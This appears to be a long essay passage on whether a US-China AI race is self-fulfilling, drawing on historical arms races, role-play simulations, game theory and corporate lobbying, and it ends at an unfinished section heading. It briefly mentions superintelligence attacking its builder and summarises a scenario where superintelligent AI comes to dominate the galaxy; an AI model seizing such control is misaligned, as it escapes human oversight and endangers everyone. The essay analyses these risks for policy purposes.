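President Dwight Eisenhower had at least partly chosen not to race. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had made him doubt the alarming estimates, and he resisted calls for a crash programme, although he could not explain why without revealing the flights. Kennedy expanded missile production early in 1961 and kept expanding it after the September estimate. The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and put 656 other missiles on submarines. The air force had wanted thousands of Minutemen, and officials later recalled that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Congress would not accept many fewer than 1,000.

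A better estimate made the race less frantic but did not stop it. The mistake had already led to budgets, factories and political promises that remained after it was corrected. Holloway said that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union decided to match American numbers, mainly because its leaders believed that the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals. The mistaken belief in a gap thus helped to cause the Soviet build-up.

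### Germ weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered America's stocks destroyed. His government knew little about the Soviet programme and preferred restraint whatever the Soviets did. American officials thought germs were unreliable in battle and believed that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also feared that further American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

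The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing or possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it in a network of civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth about the programme only in 1992.

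Some Soviet scientists said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false hints of a secret weapons programme. If so, the United States gave up the weapons and then weakened the Soviet Union's reasons for doing the same.

Of the five cases, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that a treaty can work on trust. It also shows that a country can hold back while its rival cheats. The United States suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk but did not restart its own programme, because it still had nuclear weapons and still saw little use for biological ones.

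### Which lessons apply to AI?

In four of the five cases, leaders overestimated what a rival had done or was about to do. In the other, American officials long underestimated a rival's work on germ weapons. Warnings about China may therefore be exaggerated, but they cannot all be assumed false. It is better to check them before committing large sums, because the Manhattan Project and the missile programme both continued after the intelligence changed.

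AI differs from all these weapons because private companies now pay for most of its development. A government could cancel a battleship by removing it from the budget, but these companies would keep going unless a law stopped them. That makes a race harder to end after its original reason has gone. But the companies also publish research and sell access to their models, so a rival's abilities are easier to judge than they were in 1909 or 1958, except for models that a company keeps to itself.

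AI also earns money. Germany saved money by giving up the naval race, and the United States lost nothing of value when it destroyed its germ weapons. Countries that slowed AI would give up products, tax revenue and perhaps medical advances. Restraint came most easily when the weapon was expensive or useless, and neither is true of AI. Limiting only the most dangerous systems would be closer to the historical successes than a general slowdown.

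The risk to the builder gives more reason for hope, because a superintelligence might attack the country that made it, whereas a hydrogen bomb in storage is unlikely to. The nearest precedent is discouraging, though. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and the government concealed the cause and continued the program. A leader who can treat an accident as local and hide it has little reason to stop. Loss of control of a superintelligence would be neither local nor easy to hide, but smaller incidents along the way might be local and easy to hide.

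Because of these differences, the hydrogen bomb committee's argument applies only partly to AI. Its members could recommend waiting because America's existing weapons made second place tolerable and because a test would be visible. Nuclear deterrence may still protect a country that comes second in AI, as Fearon argued. But training and testing a model causes no explosion that can be detected from afar, so the slower country would have less warning. Demonstrations help rivals at least as much in AI as they did with the hydrogen bomb. Chinese developers learn from American models much as Soviet physicists learned from American tests, so a leader that races also speeds up its pursuer.

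### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody has yet seen a race to superintelligence finish, but players have acted one out in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. Three of its designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with a fourth researcher, describes what usually happened.

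Players form four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses its policies and divides its research effort before learning what the others have done, and it can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a final roll determines whether it is safe, and the odds are better for teams that have done more safety research.

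Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups that played included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. The players were therefore better informed about AI than the public, and probably more worried about it than most officials.

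In the simulation games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, companies almost always competed to advance as fast as possible when research was public. Governments also raced in most games by supporting their own companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity then broke the agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave no exact counts of these outcomes.

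In almost every game, facilitators gave the team about to deploy the AI an explicit chance to wait. No team delayed deployment over an immediate safety concern, even though players often came from backgrounds where people took the danger seriously and had spent much of the game warning governments about it.

The losing side was often the most dangerous. In quite a few games the runner-up, usually a government allied with its own companies, attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attacks included hacking and military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The losers felt justified because nothing guaranteed their country's independence once the rival had the AI. The facilitators came to think that a prior agreement protecting both sides' autonomy was critical, though they admitted that a winner might not honour it.

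In some games, players paused before reaching AGI to check that their systems were safe. They often avoided a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Early talks between governments helped more than hurried ones at the end, which usually failed.

### How much can a game show?

These results are the impressions of the three facilitators, who designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and summarised the outcomes themselves. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were European or American, so the finding that China tended to act more responsibly than the United States is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of how China behaves.

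The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour. Each team had its own conditions for winning. Where a treaty existed, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it wished to cheat, an invitation a real official might never receive. Players knew the game would end within hours, and nobody could punish a betrayal on the last turn. The bakers who knew the fiftieth Sunday was their last had the same problem. A real government might also see the arrival of superintelligence as a last turn, but it would be unsure of the date, and its leaders would have to live with the result.

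Role-play is better at revealing moves that planners have overlooked, such as the losing teams' attacks, than at showing how likely those moves are. None of the five historical races ended with the weaker side attacking to stop a particular weapon. But many historians think that fear of falling behind contributed to war in 1914, when German generals expected Russia's army to be too strong for them by about 1917. An attack by the losing side is therefore plausible, but we cannot tell from 43 games whether its probability is 5 percent or 50 percent.

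Laboratory experiments can measure such tendencies more carefully, because every player faces the same rules and the researchers can count each choice. In the most relevant recent one, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found in 2026 that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the follower gambles because it would probably lose otherwise. However, unsafe players in the experiment risked only their own ruin, and the Intelligence Rising teams had only a game to lose, so neither case shows whether people would gamble as readily with everyone's survival.

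If falling behind does make players reckless, a leader that extends its lead may make itself less safe. Britain could outbuild Germany at sea without provoking a desperate response because Germany had other ways to protect itself. An American government that wanted a large lead in AI would have to convince China that it could still protect itself in second place. Players of Intelligence Rising rarely managed to convince each other of this.

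## Can predicting a race bring it about?

In a stag hunt, whether both sides hold back or race depends on what each expects the other to do. Predicting a race can change those expectations, and therefore the outcome. The sociologist Merton (1948) named such predictions in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defining them as false beliefs about a situation that lead people to act in ways that make the beliefs true.

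Merton illustrated the idea with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when enough people withdraw their savings, the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof. He mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination but also mentioned war. If two nations believe war between them is inevitable, each sees the other's precautions as preparations for attack and builds up its own weapons, which makes war more likely.

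Merton required the belief to be false at the start. That condition fits the stag hunt badly, because a prediction that both hunters will chase rabbits is neither true nor false before either has decided what to do. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) therefore allows the belief to be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality.

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief simply reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so they are following a convention. Officials who want to race because China is racing could be in either position. If they know that China is racing partly because of them, they can look for a way for both countries to change at the same time, as Swedish drivers did when they all moved to the right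 one morning in 1967. If they think China's behaviour doesn't depend on theirs, they will see no point in trying.

### Can a public forecast still be right?

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose that 8,000 people would visit a beach on Saturday if nobody forecast the crowd. If the local radio station forecasts it, some people stay away, and the number who come is 9,000 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 8,000 would bring only 5,000 people, but a forecast of 6,000 would bring exactly 6,000.

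More generally, let P be the forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. A public forecast is correct when R(P) = P. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists if R is bounded (the outcome has upper and lower limits) and continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump). On a graph, R then starts on or above the diagonal line where forecast and outcome are equal and ends on or below it, so R must meet the line somewhere.

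Finding that value is harder, because the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found that in a more general model of markets, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Two countries in a stag hunt copy each other, while people choosing a beach try to avoid each other. A forecast that the countries will race, or that they will hold back, therefore comes true if both believe it. Palacio-Vera reached a similar result for large groups of people who want to do whatever they expect others to do: a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have made a correct forecast in private. So if someone predicts a race and one follows, that is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the two countries.

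Even honest forecasters may have a reason to bias their forecasts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that when policymakers act on a forecast, the most accurate forecast is generally biased unless the forecaster knows how they will react. Suppose an intelligence agency forecasts the AI spending of a rival that would spend $60 billion if left alone. The agency's government spends more when it sees the forecast, and the rival responds by adding half the forecast amount to its $60 billion. A forecast of $120 billion then comes true.

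Now suppose the rival is equally likely to add 30 or 70 percent of the forecast figure. An agency minimising its average squared error, which counts large misses heavily, would forecast about $103 billion, even though it would then expect the rival to spend about $112 billion. The lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, so the agency is less likely to be badly wrong.

### How a forecast can tip the balance

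The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can show how much a forecast has to change. In that model, a country should hold back if q, the probability it gives to its rival holding back, is greater than the gain from speed divided by the shared cost, c. That is, it should hold back if

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

This condition follows from RAND's payoffs, but the examples here are illustrations, not RAND's findings. With the earlier gain from speed of 1.6 and c at 3, a country does better by restraining itself if it is more than about 53 percent confident that the other will too. At 60 percent confidence, it can expect 4.16 from restraint and 3.96 from accelerating. If a forecast of a race lowers its confidence to 50 percent, it can expect 3.7 from restraint and 3.8 from accelerating, so it accelerates. If the forecast has the same effect on both countries, the race happens as predicted, and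 each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get from mutual restraint.

| Shared cost, c | Confidence needed | At 60% confidence | At 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | none is enough | race | race |
| **2** | 80% | race | race |
| **3** | 53% | hold back | race |
| **6** | 27% | hold back | hold back |

When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if they trusted each other completely, so the forecast changes nothing. When c is 6, the forecast doesn't lower confidence enough to start a race. A fall in confidence from 60 to 50 percent starts a race only if c is in the narrow range between about 2.7 and 3.2. A more alarming forecast that lowered confidence to 20 percent would start one at any c between about 2.7 and 8.

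A country can react to a forecast without believing it. Suppose Beijing dismisses a forecast of a race but thinks there is an even chance that Washington believes it and will race. Beijing can then be at most 50 percent confident that Washington will hold back. If c is 3, that is too little confidence for Beijing to hold back, so it races.

Talk about the prize can lead a government to race, just as talk about the rival can. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he implies that second place is worth little. If a government comes to think second place is worth 0 instead of 2, its gain from speed rises from 1.6 to 2. To hold back, it must then be 67 percent confident that its rival will hold back too, up from 53 percent. A government that was 60 percent confident would now race, even though its view of the rival had not changed.

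Optimistic forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If two countries are each 50 percent confident that the other will hold back, a forecast of restraint that raised this to 60 percent would lead both to do so. But governments may be slower to believe good news about a rival than bad news, and a forecast they don't believe can't change what they do.

### What has race talk changed?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early warning about such effects in AI. They assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the American defence think tank CNAS, warned that the perception of a race would prompt countries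 to rush out unsafe systems.

American companies that talk about beating China usually want to persuade Washington, but Werner pointed out that Beijing can hear them too. If Chinese leaders believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they might try to catch up, or try to stop American AI by disrupting the production of advanced chips, even by moving against Taiwan. Werner thought each side's fear would confirm the other's.

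China has certainly responded to American restrictions, not just to American talk of a race. After Washington restricted chip exports, Beijing limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But the fund was the third in a series that began in 2014, before Americans began to worry about losing an AI race. Years of American talk about AGI also had not led Beijing to concentrate its computing power by 2026. The race narrative may have affected China mainly by helping American officials justify the chip restrictions.

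There is better evidence that the narrative affected American policy. In January 2025 Axios reported, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that every move by Biden's senior officials "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", based on conversations with them. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Even so, invoking the race does not determine which proposal succeeds, since Biden's officials invoked it to withhold chips and Trump's invoked it to sell them.

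The effect on budgets is harder to isolate. In 2021 Eric Schmidt's commission cited China when it called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. By 2024 the Pentagon's request had slightly more than doubled. The commission may have contributed to the increase, but ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and would have drawn the Pentagon's attention to AI anyway.

*Against the new space race* argues that race rhetoric puts pressure on governments to regulate less. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release, used it that way. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, including that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. The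 warning about China may have helped defeat the bill, but the veto alone does not show that it did.

Race talk can also weaken people who argue for caution. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published Trump's AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is a second-hand report of one remark, and it doesn't identify any decision that went against them. A year later, at the same conference, Xi called for measures against loss of control, so the advocates of guardrails had not lost the argument, at least in public.

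American advocates of caution have faced similar trouble. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks make cooperation politically riskier, but they did not stop Trump from agreeing to talks on AI with Xi in May.

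Belief in an arms race could also hinder joint research. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, expected a government with this belief to be more reluctant to share data and software, even for purposes such as preventing pandemics.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

In June 2026 the University of Cambridge published a collection of essays by British and other experts. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they argued that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. To show that predicting a race helps cause it, one has to rule out the simpler explanation that rivalry between the United States and China causes both the predictions and the race.

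Biggs's test is to imagine changing the belief while leaving everything else as it was. If the outcome would also change, the prediction was self-fulfilling rather than simply correct. The test is hard to apply because nobody can rerun the past decade without the race narrative.

Research on bank runs, Merton's example, gives reason for caution. In the American panic of 1893, runs seem to have forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals. But Biggs found little evidence that runs often ruined sound banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed had already differed in important ways from those that survived, and many of the depositors who panicked may have been right about their banks.

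Studies of teachers also suggest that self-fulfilling beliefs are possible but not especially common. Researchers told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, had unusual promise. When they did this at the start of the school year, about 63 percent of those pupils later scored above the median of the other pupils, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In ordinary classrooms, though, teachers' expectations are usually accurate, so teachers hold few false beliefs that could become true.

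Researchers could test the effect of race talk by giving officials identical facts about China's chips and spending, describing the situation to half of them as a race, and comparing the budgets and safety rules that each group would approve. A difference would show that the framing can affect decisions, but not how often real leaders misjudge their rivals. The study could also understate the effect, because an official who reads one briefing may react less than one who has heard about the race for years.

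A historical belief that turned out to be false can sometimes substitute for an experiment. The missile gap was one such belief, and it suggests that a mistaken forecast can speed up a race between existing rivals, but not that the forecast created the rivalry.

China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, and American fears of losing followed, so Americans did not invent Chinese ambition. But a country can want to lead without being willing to sacrifice safety for speed. The prediction that might fulfil itself was that neither side could risk restraint. Most talk of that kind came after 2021, as officials began to expect AGI soon.

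Rivalry and race talk may both help cause a race. Suppose that rivalry alone would make a race 50 percent likely, and that race talk raises this to 70 percent. If a race then happens, there is a two-in-seven chance that it would not have happened without the talk. Critics of the race narrative need only show that race talk makes a race more likely. People who call the race inevitable have a much harder task, because they must show that rivalry alone would make it almost certain.

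### Predictions that prevent what they describe

Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true. A radio warning about a traffic jam, for example, can send so many drivers another way that the road stays clear. Someone might similarly predict an AI race in the hope of alarming leaders enough that they avoid it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, can be read as such a warning. In the story, an American company keeps developing more capable AI because its leaders think they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* summarises the story's two endings. Superintelligent AI ends up dominating the galaxy in "Race", while safety regulation in "Slowdown" leads to AI that benefits people enormously.

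Because the scenario has two endings, it presents disaster as the result of a decision that people could make differently, unlike a flat prediction of a race. But the endings split only late in 2027, after the United States and China have raced for most of the story. A reader could conclude that the decision matters, or that the race is already under way and there is little point in resisting it.

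Whether the warning works can depend on which lesson leaders draw from it. A country that is 60 percent confident in its rival and thinks c is 3 would hold back. If the scenario lowers its confidence to 40 percent and changes nothing else, the country races. If the country also comes to believe that a race is twice as dangerous, c rises to 6 and it needs only 27 percent confidence to hold back, so it does. But the scenario also makes AI look immensely powerful. If the country also concludes that coming first is worth 20 instead of 10, it needs 60 percent confidence to hold back, so it races.

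Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, believes that warnings have already backfired in this way. He argues that people who predict doom expect officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, but their claims about AI's power instead "whet Hegseth's appetite" (Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon). The danger is real, but Hegseth might have wanted powerful AI anyway, since it was already helping the American military choose targets.

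A traffic warning works because drivers want to avoid the road that everyone else takes. Countries in a stag hunt each want to do what the other does, so telling them only that a race is coming pushes them towards it. To prevent a race, a warning has to do more, such as convince leaders that racing would harm them more than they thought, or show them an agreement both could accept.

Sometimes no one can tell afterwards whether a warning prevented what it predicted or was wrong from the start. In a 2019 presidential debate, Andrew Yang said that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now", as Pascal and Hwang recalled. Seven years later, American companies still had the best models. Yang may have misjudged China, or warnings like his may have led to the spending and chip restrictions that kept America ahead.

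### Is it better to say nothing?

Even if predicting a race can help to start one, keeping quiet will not always prevent it, because some rivals will race whatever anyone says. Winston Churchill warned Britain in the 1930s that Germany was rearming. He exaggerated some of the figures, but Hitler would have rearmed if Churchill had kept quiet, and Britain would have been less prepared. American officials underestimated the Soviet germ-weapons programme for years, and their silence did not restrain it.

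Werner thought talk of an AI race was dangerous, but accepted that raising the alarm could be reasonable if China were fully committed to accelerating its AI and Washington were lagging behind. In 2024 Werner did not think this was the case, and judged China to be about a year behind. By the end of 2026 the gap between the best publicly available models was closer to three months, which makes the alarm easier to defend. But the gap measures what Chinese companies can do, and the case for raising the alarm also depends on what the Chinese government intends.

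Whether to warn a country about its rival depends on how likely the rival is to race anyway. Suppose, using the RAND payoffs with c at 3, that the country will hold back unless it is warned. If the rival is going to race regardless, a warning lets the country race too and raises its payoff from 1.4 to 3, a gain of 1.6. If the rival would have held back, a warning that starts a race lowers the country's payoff from 6 to 3, a loss of 3. If a warning is certain to provoke a rival that would have held back, it is therefore worth giving only when the rival is more than 65 percent likely to race anyway. If the chance of provoking such a rival is only one in four, the average loss falls to 1.8, because a country that races alone still gets 4.6. The warning is then worth giving when the rival is more than about 53 percent likely to race anyway.

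Advocates of racing often reason like depositors who hear a rumour about their bank. Biggs explained that it is rational to act on a doubtful rumour because a depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses very little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank could lose everything. This reasoning applies to AI only if a needless race would also do little harm. If racing carries a serious risk of losing control of superintelligence, racing needlessly could be a worse mistake than holding back while rivals race.

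Governments also have options between alarm and silence. An analyst can report that China has built a large data centre without adding that a race is inevitable. The analyst can also describe what China would probably do if the United States held back and if it sped up. Officials can discuss the most worrying possibilities in private, although leaks and visible preparations may reveal their conclusions to the rival.

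Merton doubted that telling people the truth would stop a self-fulfilling prophecy, because false beliefs rarely vanish when people hear the facts. Deposit insurance is a more practical precedent. Some American states adopted it in the 1920s, and Biggs cites an estimate that it halved the number of bank suspensions caused by runs, though runs caused only a small share of all suspensions. Insured depositors could still believe rumours, but they had less to lose by ignoring them.

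Verification could do something similar for countries. In the RAND example with c at 3, a country that holds back while its rival races ends up 1.6 worse off than if it had raced too. If inspectors could catch the rival early enough to halve that loss, a country would need to be only about 36 percent confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 53 percent, to hold back itself. A forecast that lowered each country's confidence from 60 to 50 percent would then no longer start a race.

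## How can one tell what people who predict a race intend?

A warning about China can change what Washington does, so people who want something from Washington have a reason to give one. Someone who says "China will race" may be doing any of five things.

| Purpose | Fuller version of the sentence | What would make the speaker drop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting** | "I expect China to race." | Evidence that China is holding back |
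| **Warning** | "China will race unless we do something." | Somebody does it |
| **Urging** | "China will race, so build faster." | The audience builds faster |
| **Bargaining** | "We will both race unless you make me an offer." | A good enough offer |
| **Justifying** | "China was going to race, so I had no choice." | People stop asking about the decision |

Someone who predicts a race may be forecasting it, urging action or justifying action, and can sincerely do more than one of these at once. But a forecaster who turns out to be wrong has a reason to admit it, while someone using the prediction to urge or justify action has no such reason as long as it persuades people.

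### Why words alone reveal little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants something different. Suppose a threat's severity is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only an adviser knows it. The government wants its spending to match the severity, and the adviser wants it to spend 10 more.

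If the government believed every number it heard, the adviser would always add 10. The government would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would add more, and exact numbers would soon be useless. The adviser can still be believed when reporting only whether the threat is below or above 30. The government then spends 15 or 65, the middle of each range. An adviser who sees a threat of exactly 30 wants spending of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so an adviser on either side of 30 gains nothing by lying. If the adviser wanted 25 more instead of 10, the government could learn nothing even from this report.

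The same problem arises in working out what a lobbyist believes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lobbyist expects a race. If lobbyists who expect a race predict one 90 percent of the time, and lobbyists who don't expect one still predict it 80 percent of the time because they benefit from it, hearing the prediction raises the reader's estimate only to 53 percent.

A costly signal is an act whose drawbacks would usually deter someone without the belief. If 60 percent of believers would do it but only 10 percent of others, seeing it raises the estimated chance that someone is a believer from 50 to 86 percent. Spending is good evidence of a belief only if it would be much less worthwhile without that belief. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that its Stargate data centres would bring over $400 billion of investment in three years. Spending on that scale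 is good evidence that a company expects customers, but poor evidence that it expects China to race, because the data centres would be worth building without a Chinese rival.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a further weakness of talk between rivals. In the RAND stag hunt with a shared cost of 3, a country that plans to race gets 4.6 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival races too. It therefore gains by promising restraint, just as an honest country does, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. Announcing a race is odder, because it encourages the rival to race, which leaves the announcing country worse off whether or not it plans to race. A government in a stag hunt that announces a race anyway is probably talking to its own voters, or threatening its rival in the hope of a deal.

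### Six questions

Readers can't see what a speaker believes, but they can ask:

- Does the speaker name conditions under which the race would not happen? If nothing could contradict a forecast, it is probably serving some other purpose.
- What does the speaker ask for, and would they want it even if China were no threat?
- Does the speaker gain if the audience agrees?
- Does the speaker tell other audiences the same thing?
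- Has the speaker acted on the prediction when doing so was expensive?
- Does the speaker revise the prediction when the evidence changes?

Critics of the race narrative mostly ask who gains from it. On its own, that is weak evidence of intent, because nearly everyone who speaks about AI policy has a job, a company or a cause that depends on that policy.

### What people have asked for in China's name

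American companies began using Chinese competition as an argument against regulation soon after Beijing published its AI plan in 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that, if senators proposed breaking up Facebook, his notes for the hearing had him reply that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2016 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

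Companies have since drawn different conclusions from the same rivalry. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, wanted the Pentagon to buy more of it. Nvidia, which sells chips, said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter limits on the chips those developers can get. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In each case, the policy presented as the way to beat China also suited the company's business. Nvidia and Anthropic can't both be right about chip exports, though both may be sincere.

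Abiri, a legal scholar, examined how officials and companies use the rivalry to argue against safety rules. He called their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up oversight because speed does more for its security. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, for example, he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law, though Abiri described the security argument as nearly irresistible.

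According to Abiri, the argument works only if a lead lasts, rules greatly slow developers down, and going faster makes a country safer. He disputed the first assumption by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The figures undermine hopes of a lasting lead, but an advocate of racing could also use them to argue that America must move faster.

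Abiri found a similar pattern in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls. He acknowledged that outsiders must infer Beijing's reasons from public statements and changes to the rules, because its officials deliberate in private.

The people who did this research have interests too. Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, but an author writing to please Beijing would hardly have accused it of the same behaviour. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and may therefore welcome criticism of people who oppose AI regulation. But the article also reported that the foundation had funded RAND and another think tank that appear to have shaped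 the Biden administration's thinking about a race. That is embarrassing for the foundation, so the article deserves more trust than one that flattered its funder. The journalist and Transformer's editor also co-wrote the paper behind much of the article, so the article and the paper don't count as independent evidence.

This research shows that people used the rivalry to get what they wanted, but not that they disbelieved in it. The Transformer article accepted that some were "true believers".

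### OpenAI, from 2017 to 2026

According to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials from 2017 onwards about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

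Altman's claim does badly on the first three questions, because he named no condition or source that anyone could check and he asked for money for his own company. He may still have believed it, since China published its national AI plan that year and rumours about it could easily have been exaggerated. But if he had only heard a rumour, he should have said so.

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws, the right to train models on copyrighted works, public support for data centres, and faster government purchases of AI. It invoked China in every proposal, and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions.

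One way to test such a list is to ask which requests the company would still make if China were not a rival. OpenAI would still make nearly all of them, because any AI company would like fewer laws, more data, cheaper power and another large customer. The main exceptions are measures aimed at China, such as export controls. A policy can help both a company and its country, but fear of China evidently didn't determine what was on the list.

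In the passage on copyright, OpenAI did state a condition. It said "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much worse its models would be without those works, so a reader can't tell whether losing them would end the race or only make it a little harder. At the time, authors and newspapers were suing the company over its use of copyrighted works.

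Altman's tone had changed by September 2026, when he told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's position had changed less, since it had already offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 and the government's review of the company's new model was still voluntary. OpenAI later went further by proposing shared limits on AI.

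Altman attributed his concern to the speed of progress rather than to one incident, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). So he revised his position because of evidence about AI, not about China. Chinese developers were closer behind than in 2017, which alone would have been a reason to hurry. Either he had come to think the danger outweighed the rivalry, or the rivalry had never mattered to him as much as he told officials.

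### An advertisement for winning

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that America "must win the AI war". According to *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), Wang said his recommendations were prompted by a White House eager to support technology and hear from industry. He thus attributed the timing to a receptive White House rather than to anything China had done, although his accompanying letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, also cited Chinese advances over the previous month.

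Wang's first request in the letter was about how the government divides its AI budget. He wrote that leading technology companies spend about 60 percent on computing power, 30 percent on data and 10 percent on algorithms, while the government spends roughly 90 percent on algorithms. Scale sells data, and matching the companies' split would raise data's share of the government's AI budget to about 30 percent, from roughly 10 percent at most. Wang also wanted the government to spend more overall, and he ended by offering Scale as a partner. The company has marketed Donovan, its decision-making software for the military, as "Ammunition in the AI War".

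Wang's message was fairly consistent. In April 2025 he told a House committee that the United States had to stay ahead of China in a global race (Wang, 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). But he was also one of three people who proposed MAIM, under which states would deter each other from building superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if the "war" is about how quickly governments and armies adopt AI. A reader who took the advertisement as a call to build superintelligence first would have misunderstood him, and he did little to prevent that.

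### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

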